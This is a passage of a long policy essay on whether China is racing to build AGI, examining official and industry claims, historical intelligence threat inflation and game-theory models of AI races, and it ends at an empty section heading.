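Company statements like these help to attract investors and recruits, so they are weak evidence, in China as in California. But the fact that they don't come from the government is no reason to dismiss them. People who say that America is racing to AGI mostly mean its companies, since the federal government has no AGI programme, although a congressional commission asked for one in 2024. By the same standard, some Chinese companies are racing too, with fewer chips. Comparing OpenAI's ambitions with the State Council's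 plans understates China's ambition, and comparing Z.ai's ambitions with the White House's plans overstates it. Kaufmann's warning about double standards applies to both comparisons.

One difference is that Beijing can put more pressure on its companies than Washington usually can. Mint reports that Anthropic's release of Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai claimed to have done so. Beijing's reaction supports both Aschenbrenner's prediction that China's leaders would respond once they saw what AI could do and Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that American racing will draw China in. But Beijing was alarmed by a working American hacking tool, so toning down the warnings would probably not have prevented its reaction.

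#### What officials say

Chinese officials now discuss very powerful AI more openly than the AI+ Initiative suggests. In the 2025 edition of its safety framework, China's internet regulator wrote that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. The claim that Beijing regards such systems as science fiction is therefore out of date. But both statements are about the dangers of AI, so they don't show that China is trying to build superintelligence.

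Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" in an article on 13 September 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. In Cowhig's translation, he asks China to mobilise resources nationwide and achieve a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities. An American reader could easily take this for an announcement of a race to AGI.

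In the same passage, though, Chen asks for "an application-oriented approach". Most of the six dangers he lists would worry a security minister even if AI were not much better than today's. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* summarizes them as political manipulation, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly, disruption of government and society, and changes in warfare. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), his remedies include a platform for monitoring AI risks, faster lawmaking and more research into chips and software. None of these newspapers reports him calling for AGI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and rivalry with other powers.

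Chen was already thinking along these lines in April, when he listed the great-power technology contest among six kinds of threat to China, alongside separatism and espionage (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). In May, Yu, who runs a state research institute for information technology, also treated faster AI development as a strategic question for the country, writing in the same party journal (*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, 2026).

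Senior Chinese officials do believe they are in a race with the United States over AI, but they describe it as a race for leadership in a general technology and for freedom from American control of it. Chen, objecting to foreign monopoly, complains that a country that is ahead will use "national security" as an excuse to cut others off. Americans make almost the same complaint about what China would do with a lead, and each government can find support for its fears in the other's export controls. This is an ordinary security dilemma, which can arise even if neither country is pursuing AGI.

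### What the American agencies claim

In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, repeated the claim to a House committee on 19 March (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Neither the assessment nor her statement mentions AGI or superintelligence.

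The agencies support the claim by saying that China is driving the adoption of AI at scale, at home and abroad, and that it has talent, data, government money and foreign partners to help it. That describes something like the AI+ Initiative. The assessment doesn't name its source for the 2030 date, but the date was already public. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, the State Council published a plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

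A reader could therefore accept everything the agencies wrote about Chinese AI and still think that China isn't racing to AGI. The agencies don't claim that it is, so their assessment isn't proof of such a race. But that doesn't mean they have ruled one out. The published assessment concentrates on the next year and leaves out classified material, where they may have written more about the subject.

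The agencies were more careful about Taiwan in the same document. They judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, and they listed what Beijing would probably weigh before using force, including whether the United States would intervene. This gives readers a fair idea of what China's decision depends on. On AI, the agencies gave one aim and one date, but did not say how firmly Beijing holds to either or what might change its mind.

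The agencies' 2025 edition said China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the world's "most influential" AI power by 2030. Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reported this simply as an attempt to become the top AI power. The 2026 edition replaced "most influential" with "leader" and did not state how confident the agencies were. The change in wording is small, but "leader" is easier to misread, because it could mean the country whose technology most people use or the one with the most powerful model.

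### Mirror imaging in both directions

An American analyst who has spent years among AI researchers in San Francisco may find it obvious that AGI is possible soon and that whoever gets it first will dominate the world. If the analyst assumes that Chinese leaders find this obvious too, every chip factory will look like part of an AGI programme. But a Chinese leader could see AI as a way to run factories with fewer young workers, or as a source of rumours that might weaken the party. Chen's article is much closer to this view than to the American one.

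Mirror imaging can also lead analysts to miss a threat. American companies have mostly pursued AGI by training large language models with more and more data and computing power. An analyst who assumes this is the only way will see that China has too few Nvidia chips and conclude that it can't be trying very hard. William Hannas, a former CIA officer who studies Chinese science at Georgetown's CSET, has argued for years that this view overlooks much of what China does. He and his colleagues read research in Chinese and find prominent scientists who doubt that language models alone will ever lead to general intelligence. The Chinese state also funds work on AI modelled on the brain and on embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world through a robot or a simulated body.

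One of these scientists is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to run a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing. In 2023 he urged China to treat AGI as it had treated "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave it nuclear weapons and space rockets. His institute has built a simulated child called Tong Tong, which is supposed to learn from its surroundings and act on its own values. A ranking of countries by the size of their language models would not capture any of this.

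People who say China isn't racing to build AGI usually argue that Beijing wants to spread AI through the economy instead. Hannas's work also weakens this argument, which is their best one. If machines can become generally intelligent by acting in the real world, putting AI into factories, cars and whole cities is also a way of working towards AGI. Hannas and his colleagues have described Wuhan, where researchers and officials are trying out AI across the city, as an alternative springboard to AGI.

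I think Hannas gives analysts good reason to look beyond large language models, but much less reason to believe that China is about to reach AGI by another method. Nobody has yet shown that the alternatives work well enough to matter, and the Chinese systems that come closest to American ones are large language models built in much the same way. Zhu's proposal is also evidence that China had no crash programme in 2023, since he wouldn't have needed to ask for one that already existed.

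### Team B

The best-known accusation of mirror imaging in American intelligence came from Team B, the hard-liners who wrote the rival estimate of 1976. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, had let several teams of outsiders examine the agency's secret evidence. "Team B" usually means the team on Soviet strategic objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

Pipes's team charged that CIA analysts relied too much on photographs and other technical data and interpreted them as though Soviet planners thought like Americans. Americans believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, so they assumed the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter one. Team B pointed to Soviet military writings about fighting and winning. The charge had some merit, since the assumption that the Soviets wanted only deterrence had led to the low missile forecasts of the 1960s.

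The team then substituted its own picture of Soviet ambition, which was worse than the one it replaced. It suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. The team also had no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting American submarines without listening for them, but it found the absence of one hard to understand after so much Soviet research, and suggested that some might already be in service. After the records were opened, Garthoff found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its corrections on specific points always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

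Those errors all ran in the same direction, which is one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation. The submarine argument could easily recur with AI. An analyst who is sure that China wants AGI could treat the lack of a visible programme as proof that one is well hidden, and then no finding would count against the theory.

Team B was right that analysts shouldn't assume the Soviets thought like Americans, but that didn't establish how the Soviets did think. In the AI debate, hawks may assume that Xi thinks like a Silicon Valley executive, and doves may assume that Beijing is as sceptical of AGI as they are. Exposing either assumption removes a bad argument, but it likewise doesn't establish whether China is racing to AGI.

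### Signs of a crash programme

China's own history suggests what evidence might distinguish a crash programme from ordinary industrial policy. In 1962 the party put its nuclear weapons effort under a special commission led by the premier, Zhou Enlai. The physicist Wang Ganchang took a false name and disappeared from public life for 17 years. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret program. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, was reading journals in a library and saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

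The table sets out what to look for in AI.

| What to watch | Crash programme for AGI | Ordinary industrial policy | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The state takes them from competing companies and gives them to one project | Companies and local governments compete for them | Spread among many companies |
| Applications | Factories and public services lose computing power to the training of one model | Applications get priority | AI+ puts applications first |
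| Researchers | The best leave rival companies for one site and stop publishing | They change jobs and publish | No known mass transfer |
| Models | The leading laboratories stop releasing their best work | Companies release models to win users | DeepSeek and Z.ai still release models |
| Command | One body with a deadline answers to the top leadership | Many ministries share the work | No known AGI body of this kind |

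The table omits large data centres, subsidies for chip factories and speeches about strategic technology because a government would want all of them whether or not it had a crash programme to build AGI. They are therefore weak evidence of such a programme. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that China has one. She thinks the probability of seeing large new data centres is 95 per cent if it does and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, seeing them multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, which raises her estimate from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

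Now suppose that if there is a crash programme, she has a 50 per cent chance of seeing the state pool its companies' chips, since it might hide the transfer. If there isn't one, the chance is 2 per cent. Seeing the pooling multiplies the odds by 25 and raises her estimate to about 74 per cent. If she looks and doesn't see it, her estimate falls to a little over 5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that one sign that is much more likely under a crash programme can outweigh many speeches, and that failing to find it should reassure her somewhat without settling the matter.

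Each sign also has innocent explanations. A company might stop releasing its models because it wants to charge for them, or because the security ministry fears foreign hackers. Z.ai's reported trouble getting chips could mean that there is no national effort to supply it, or that a national effort is taking the chips. Analysts would want to see several signs together and to know where the chips had gone.

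These signs are also more likely to reveal a government's crash programme than a company's. Z.ai could put most of its computing power into self-improving AI without a commission, a secret site or any change in national policy. To detect that, analysts would have to learn how the company divides its chips between research and paying customers. They should also watch embodied AI, where a serious push might show up as large fleets of robots collecting data for a single laboratory, long before anyone built an unusually large computing cluster.

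## Who uses the warnings, and for what

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He wanted billions of dollars for his company. The intelligence agencies reportedly found no evidence of the project. In 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of a congressional commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund a crash programme, but its long report contained no evidence of the race.

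Both men may have believed what they said, since people often find it easy to believe in a threat they would gain from. But others gain when Americans stop worrying about China, including companies that want to sell it chips. A reader who ignored everyone with an interest in the question would have very few sources left.

### How a warning gets bent

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders are most likely to pressure intelligence analysts after publicly committing to a disputed policy, because they need to win over doubters and a secret estimate carries more authority than a speech.

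One of his cases dates from 1969, when the Nixon administration was defending a new anti-missile system against a sceptical Senate. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had said publicly that the Soviets were seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. The intelligence agencies called this unlikely in a paragraph of their draft estimate. One of Laird's assistants pointed out the contradiction to Richard Helms, the CIA's director, and Helms cut the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence office then restored it as a footnote.

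Leaders sometimes want a lower estimate of a threat. In 1967 the Johnson administration was telling Americans that the war in Vietnam was going well, and CIA director Richard Helms accepted a military count of enemy forces that was far below his own analysts' figure.

Pressure can affect intelligence estimates even when no one asks for a change. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances that is teaching American intelligence officers to keep quiet. An analyst who fears for her job can leave out the paragraph that would annoy the White House without falsifying anything. This is a reason to look for what future estimates of Chinese AI omit, although it doesn't show that anyone has distorted one.

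Officials can also leave an estimate unchanged but choose which parts to release. In December 1957 the agencies forecast "up to" 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. Someone who quoted the 500 without the "up to" would have inflated the threat while citing a real estimate.

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains why groups outside government exaggerate foreign threats. A military build-up brings large gains to a few companies and services, while each taxpayer pays only a little, so those companies and services have a much stronger reason to organise. They often have information that others lack, as the Air Force did when it kept its own list of suspected Soviet missile sites. They also back each other's programmes, until the country is doing more than any one of them wanted. After years of repeating a story, they may come to believe it or find that they can't drop it.

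Snyder's theory fits AI only partly. Technology companies do have concentrated interests and private knowledge, but they disagree sharply about what the government should do.

### What Altman told the officials

The story about Altman comes from "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026. The reporters discussed it, and how Altman sells his products to regulators and world leaders, in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman met intelligence officials in 2017 and told them about the supposed Chinese programme. According to Transformer, he also said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later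 concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Transformer's story includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI, doesn't name the official, and describes conversations that began nine years before it appeared. Altman may have been passing on a rumour, or he may have read too much into China's plan, published that July, to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the claim itself was probably false, since one of China's best-known AI scientists was still urging the state to start a programme of this kind in 2023.

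The episode shows why privileged information is hard to judge. In 2017 few officials knew much about AGI, so a listener could easily forget that Altman was an expert on AI and not on Beijing's plans. In this case the officials could check with their own sources. OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

Members of the public can't check in the same way, and they now hear similar claims regularly. OpenAI's March 2025 submission on AI policy mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and in connection with every policy it proposes. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. Each request has some logic. For example, if Chinese companies train on every book they can find and American ones can't, the Americans might lose ground. But Kaufmann advised suspicion when someone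 makes worst-case claims on many unrelated questions, and a company that cites the same threat for every policy it wants deserves some of that suspicion too.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also asked for long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces. Helberg later became an under secretary of state.

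The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report on the day it came out and published his findings in Obsolete as *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In its 793 pages and 344 endnotes, he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. Reuters nevertheless printed Helberg's claim about China unchallenged, in a story that far more people would read than the report.

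Lovely also looked at China's 2017 plan, which people often cite as proof of a race. It set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in Lovely's conversion. That was only a little above the $155 billion Chinese market Statista was forecasting for 2030, and below the $224 billion it forecast for the United States. The comparison suggests an ordinary industrial policy, though a sales target is weak evidence about secret research.

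He also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. These errors are embarrassing but have little bearing on what China is doing. The commission's inconsistent definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It described AGI both as matching or exceeding human ability and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Those two achievements could be years apart, and Congress would need to know which one it was funding.

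Lovely asked why, if Helberg had evidence that China was racing, that evidence was missing. He didn't claim to know that China wasn't racing. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

The best defence of the commission is that if private laboratories are close to building something with great military value, and foreign spies can easily steal it, the government has a reason to step in whether or not China is racing to build it too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the commission's recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for the government to help secure the most advanced AI research. The paper draws on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

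A defender could add that the commission exists to warn Congress early, and that DeepSeek's founder had already said his company was aiming for AGI. If losing a race would be catastrophic, even a modest chance that China had entered one could justify an expensive response.

These arguments are reasonable, but they support a different recommendation. A government can protect laboratories from spies without racing anyone, and *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. If there was a modest chance that China was racing, it was reasonable to tell Congress so, but Helberg said "China is racing towards AGI" without expressing any doubt. That inflated the threat, whether or not a secret programme existed.

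### One warning, opposed policies

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied this pattern more broadly in a 2026 paper, "When the chips are down". Their historical analysis traces what companies and officials said about China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and hearings, along with the policies they sought. The paper finds that the technology industry has used the story of a race to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer presents much of the research.

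The table gives examples from Liu's account. The last column lists commercial interests, which may or may not explain what people said.

| Policy | How China comes into the argument | Who has made it | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip exports | China could win militarily and economically if it builds powerful AI first | Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Sell more chips abroad | America wins when the world depends on its technology | Nvidia | Sales |
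| Buy more military AI | The country that adopts new technology fastest wins wars | Palantir, Scale AI | Pentagon contracts |
| Avoid new AI rules | Regulation would let China take the lead | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a Meta-funded advocacy group | Lower costs and fewer legal duties |

The dispute over chips is the clearest case of one threat supporting opposite policies. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that chips are China's main weakness because it is so far behind in computing power, and that America should use controls to keep them scarce. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* reports another Institute for Progress estimate,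 that smuggling and the use of data centres abroad together roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, describes a House committee hearing in April at which the chairman called smuggling "a pervasive threat".

People who want to sell chips also say they want to beat China. They argue that Chinese companies that can't get American chips will pay to develop Chinese ones. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, says that letting Chinese developers rent chips in offshore data centres took business from Chinese chipmakers and may have let Americans see some of what the developers were doing. Phenomenal World (2025) instead attributes the growing interest in sales to American technology companies having reached the limits of what they could earn under the export controls.

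Two factual questions could help settle this: how quickly Huawei would improve with and without American competition, and how soon AGI will arrive. A temporary shortage of chips could decide who gets AGI first if it is two years away, but if it is twenty years away, China has time to build its own industry, and the controls may only encourage it. Someone can therefore take either side for honest reasons, though the companies' views match what they sell.

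Military contractors began using the argument before ChatGPT popularized AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares AI training data, won a deal worth $249 million. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

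Scale signed its deal in early 2022, and Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, so the testimony can't have helped win the deal. He had been making similar arguments for years, though, and those may still have helped. A history of statements and contracts can show who stood to gain from the warnings, but not whether officials would have bought the same things anyway.

The same difficulty arises with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The warning about China may have made the veto politically easier, but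 he didn't give it as his reason.

As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' data. By 2025 the industry was using the argument in elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it thinks would hand China superiority in AI.

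Warnings about China are useful to an industry that many voters dislike. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres near them. A company can answer that opposition more easily if it can describe its data centre as national defence. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race framing also brings American companies government patronage, perhaps from foreign governments as well as their own. Common Dreams goes too far, though, when it calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation", because Chinese models are only months behind.

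### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, takes competition between countries as given and asks whether removing safety rules would help one of them win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. In its strong form, the belief is that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

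This belief came close to becoming federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters said that without it America would lose the race to China. The ban was not enacted. Abiri says the case for such measures needs three assumptions, and he rejects all of them:

1. Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies down a great deal.
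3. Racing ahead without the rules makes the country safer overall.

Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure, because the gap can be 3 per cent on one benchmark and 28 on another. But estimates of the gap in months, which are better, also support his point. If Chinese models usually follow within four to eight months, dropping a rule brings only a brief advantage, and the rule may never be restored.

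His case against the second assumption is weaker. He says that clear rules can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The research he cites, which is mostly about pollution, finds that regulation has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The equivalent for AI would be better safety technology, which would be valuable but wouldn't prove that the rules cause no delay. Lobbyists also complain more narrowly about a patchwork of state laws, and the merits of well-designed regulation don't address that complaint.

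The effect of a regulation on America's lead depends on how long it delays new models, though both sides tend to argue about regulation in general. A safety test that delayed each new model by three weeks would use up about a sixth of a four-month lead, or about a twelfth of an eight-month lead. America would still be ahead, and a legislator could weigh the lost time against the accidents the test would prevent. A rule that delayed models by six months would use up all of a four-month lead and three quarters of an eight-month lead.

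On the third assumption, Abiri argues that weak oversight would soon make cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation easier. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it could lead companies to release AGI systems that nobody can control. A Chinese lead is only one threat to Americans' safety, and a race without rules could make the others worse.

Abiri also says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, but his argument doesn't need this claim. If his objections to the three assumptions are right, deregulation would be a mistake even if every technology executive sincerely feared China. If they are wrong, exposing the executives' motives won't establish his conclusion.

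### What a motive can and can't prove

A self-serving claim can still be true. The Army and the Navy stood to gain from their low estimates during the missile gap, but rejecting those estimates for that reason would have left only less accurate ones.

A speaker's motive affects how much a claim should change someone's mind. If a chipmaker would say that export controls don't work even if they did, its claim is almost no evidence that they don't. The evidence it offers could still be good, and a reader can check that separately.

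Some groups gain from playing down the threat. Nvidia would probably sell more chips if Americans feared China less. The Hindustan Times opinion piece on chip spying accuses the Commerce Department of being far too lax about chip controls and describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as "cosy with Nvidia". China's government also has reasons to play down the threat. According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, Chinese officials publicly insist that their country has no interest in American chips, while analysts privately admit that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without them. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China gains whenever it can slow everyone else down, because Americans will obey new AI rules and the Communist Party will make sure its own people don't.

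Beijing has also taken up the charge of threat inflation. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) describes a *Wired* investigation by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz. She reported that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, was behind a campaign to promote AI and stoke fears about China. The Communist Party obviously likes this story, but that doesn't affect whether Lorenz got it right, just as Helberg's job with Palantir doesn't affect whether China is racing.

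Critics of the race story also receive funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, one of her co-authors on the paper, edits Transformer. Liu discloses the funding in her article, and adds that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded RAND and CSET, and people who had worked at CSET helped to design the Biden administration's export controls. It has therefore funded both work that supports the race story and work that attacks it, so its funding is a poor guide to what a grantee will say.

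Each side of the AI policy debate now investigates the other's donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article that relied on a report from the Bull Moose Project. The report claims that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has given more than $611 million to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy calls the coverage deceptive. The director of Build American AI says in the *Post* article that the main result of this "doomerism" will be that America falls behind.

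Testimony is more credible when it goes against what the speaker usually says or wants. Shanahan asks for more money for military AI and still thinks the warnings are exaggerated. Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, had predicted for years that Chinese science would overtake the West. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, he reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an AI arms race. The people he met felt confident that China could catch up a few years later and make most of the money. The writer Gwern quotes this account in a comment that Lovely reprinted. It is only one man's impression and is now two years old, but Hsu had no obvious reason to invent it.

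### The standards intelligence agencies already have

American intelligence agencies have rules meant to limit these problems. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 after the failures over Iraq and revised in 2015, tells analysts to keep their work independent of politics. They must also describe how good their sources are, separate what they know from what they assume, explain their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. When they change an earlier judgment, they should say why.

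The directive also defines "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. The agencies called their 2025 judgment about China's AI strategy almost certain, so a reader could convert it into a probability, but couldn't do the same with the 2026 version.

The older practice of recording dissent has a mixed history. In 1969 it preserved the paragraph that Helms had cut. But dissent recorded in a secret document doesn't help the public until someone publishes it. In 1960 officials could see from the many dissenting footnotes how little the agencies agreed about Soviet missiles, while voters heard only about a missile gap.

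The directive doesn't bind companies or congressional commissions, and most of their warnings wouldn't meet its standards. Altman reportedly gave the officials a conclusion for which they could find no evidence. Helberg gave no odds and didn't mention any alternative explanation, such as the obvious possibility that China wanted a strong AI industry for ordinary economic reasons. OpenAI gave a date by which the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake America but didn't say how confident OpenAI was in that claim.

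Intelligence chiefs also speak in public, where they don't follow the format of a written estimate. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC in October 2026 that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "all have significant technical capability" in AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. Viewers couldn't tell from this whether Iran was as close to the United States as China was. Clayton also cited the arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, accused of hiding a recording device in an office, as a reason America must win the race. The accusation, if true, would show that somebody badly wanted OpenAI's secrets, but not that any rival was about to catch up.

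Clayton now has a second job that makes independence harder to protect. He leads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The role puts him in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The official responsible for honest estimates of Chinese AI therefore also helps run a policy that those estimates could discredit. This is close to the situation in which Rovner expects leaders to pressure analysts. The arrangement does have an advantage, because leaders also ignore intelligence, and a policy chief who reads it every day is less likely to do so.

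The 2024 commission could have met the directive's standards and still warned Congress. Suppose its staff had put the chance that China had a state programme to reach AGI first at one in four. They could have written that such a programme was unlikely, that several Chinese companies said they wanted AGI, and that confidence was low because so little was visible from outside. They could also have said that they would revise the estimate if those companies' chips were transferred to a single state laboratory. Congress might still have decided that a one-in-four chance justified a Manhattan Project, but it would have known that China probably had no state programme of this kind.

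## Whether believing a rival is close makes developers less careful

A developer that thinks a rival is two months behind will feel it has less time for testing than one that thinks the rival is a year behind. Aschenbrenner and his critics agree on this. In most game-theory models of the problem, a developer takes more risks if it believes a rival is close or already racing, but each result depends on a condition that may not hold for AI. Several leading companies have also said in their safety policies that they may relax their precautions if competitors don't match them. There is no clear public case of a warning about China causing a developer to drop a precaution.

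### How a rival responds to alarm

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways a government can bring on the conflict it fears. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but a security dilemma leads them to arm against each other, and neither realises how threatening it looks. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is watching for weakness, so a complacent government convinces the rival that it can safely go further. The usual examples are the years before 1914 for the spiral and the 1930s for failed deterrence.

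Toning down warnings about Chinese AI would help if the spiral model applies and do harm if the deterrence model does. Jervis thought that people who argued about which model was right mostly disagreed about what the rival wanted. To choose between the models, a government has to know whether the rival would stop if it felt safe. Here, Washington would need to know whether Beijing would stay out of a race to AGI if it believed America was staying out too.

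A rival's past behaviour rarely shows whether it is driven by fear or ambition, because either can lead a state to build weapons. The Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s followed the American one, which suggests a spiral driven by fear. But it continued after the Americans stopped adding missiles, which looks more like ambition. Beijing's push to match Anthropic's Mythos is just as ambiguous. China's behaviour during a long American slowdown would be much more informative, but there hasn't been one.

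*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a later article by Jervis on why spirals are hard to avoid when states can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. That distinction is hard to draw for AI, because people can use the same model to find software flaws whether they want to fix them or exploit them.

### Racing to the precipice

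Alarm about rivals also affects the people building AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this effect.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

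A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Their safety levels depend on what they know, and none can go above 1:

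- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each one chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*).
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, and chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- **Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team wins, with a safety level of *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead over the second team.

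The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Capability range and enmity | Chance of disaster, no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model because a team that knows nothing can't discover that it is in a close race. Public information is often the most dangerous because a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With private information, only a team with low capability takes big risks, and it usually loses to a more capable one. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last row, private information can be worse than public.

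#### What an inflated warning could do

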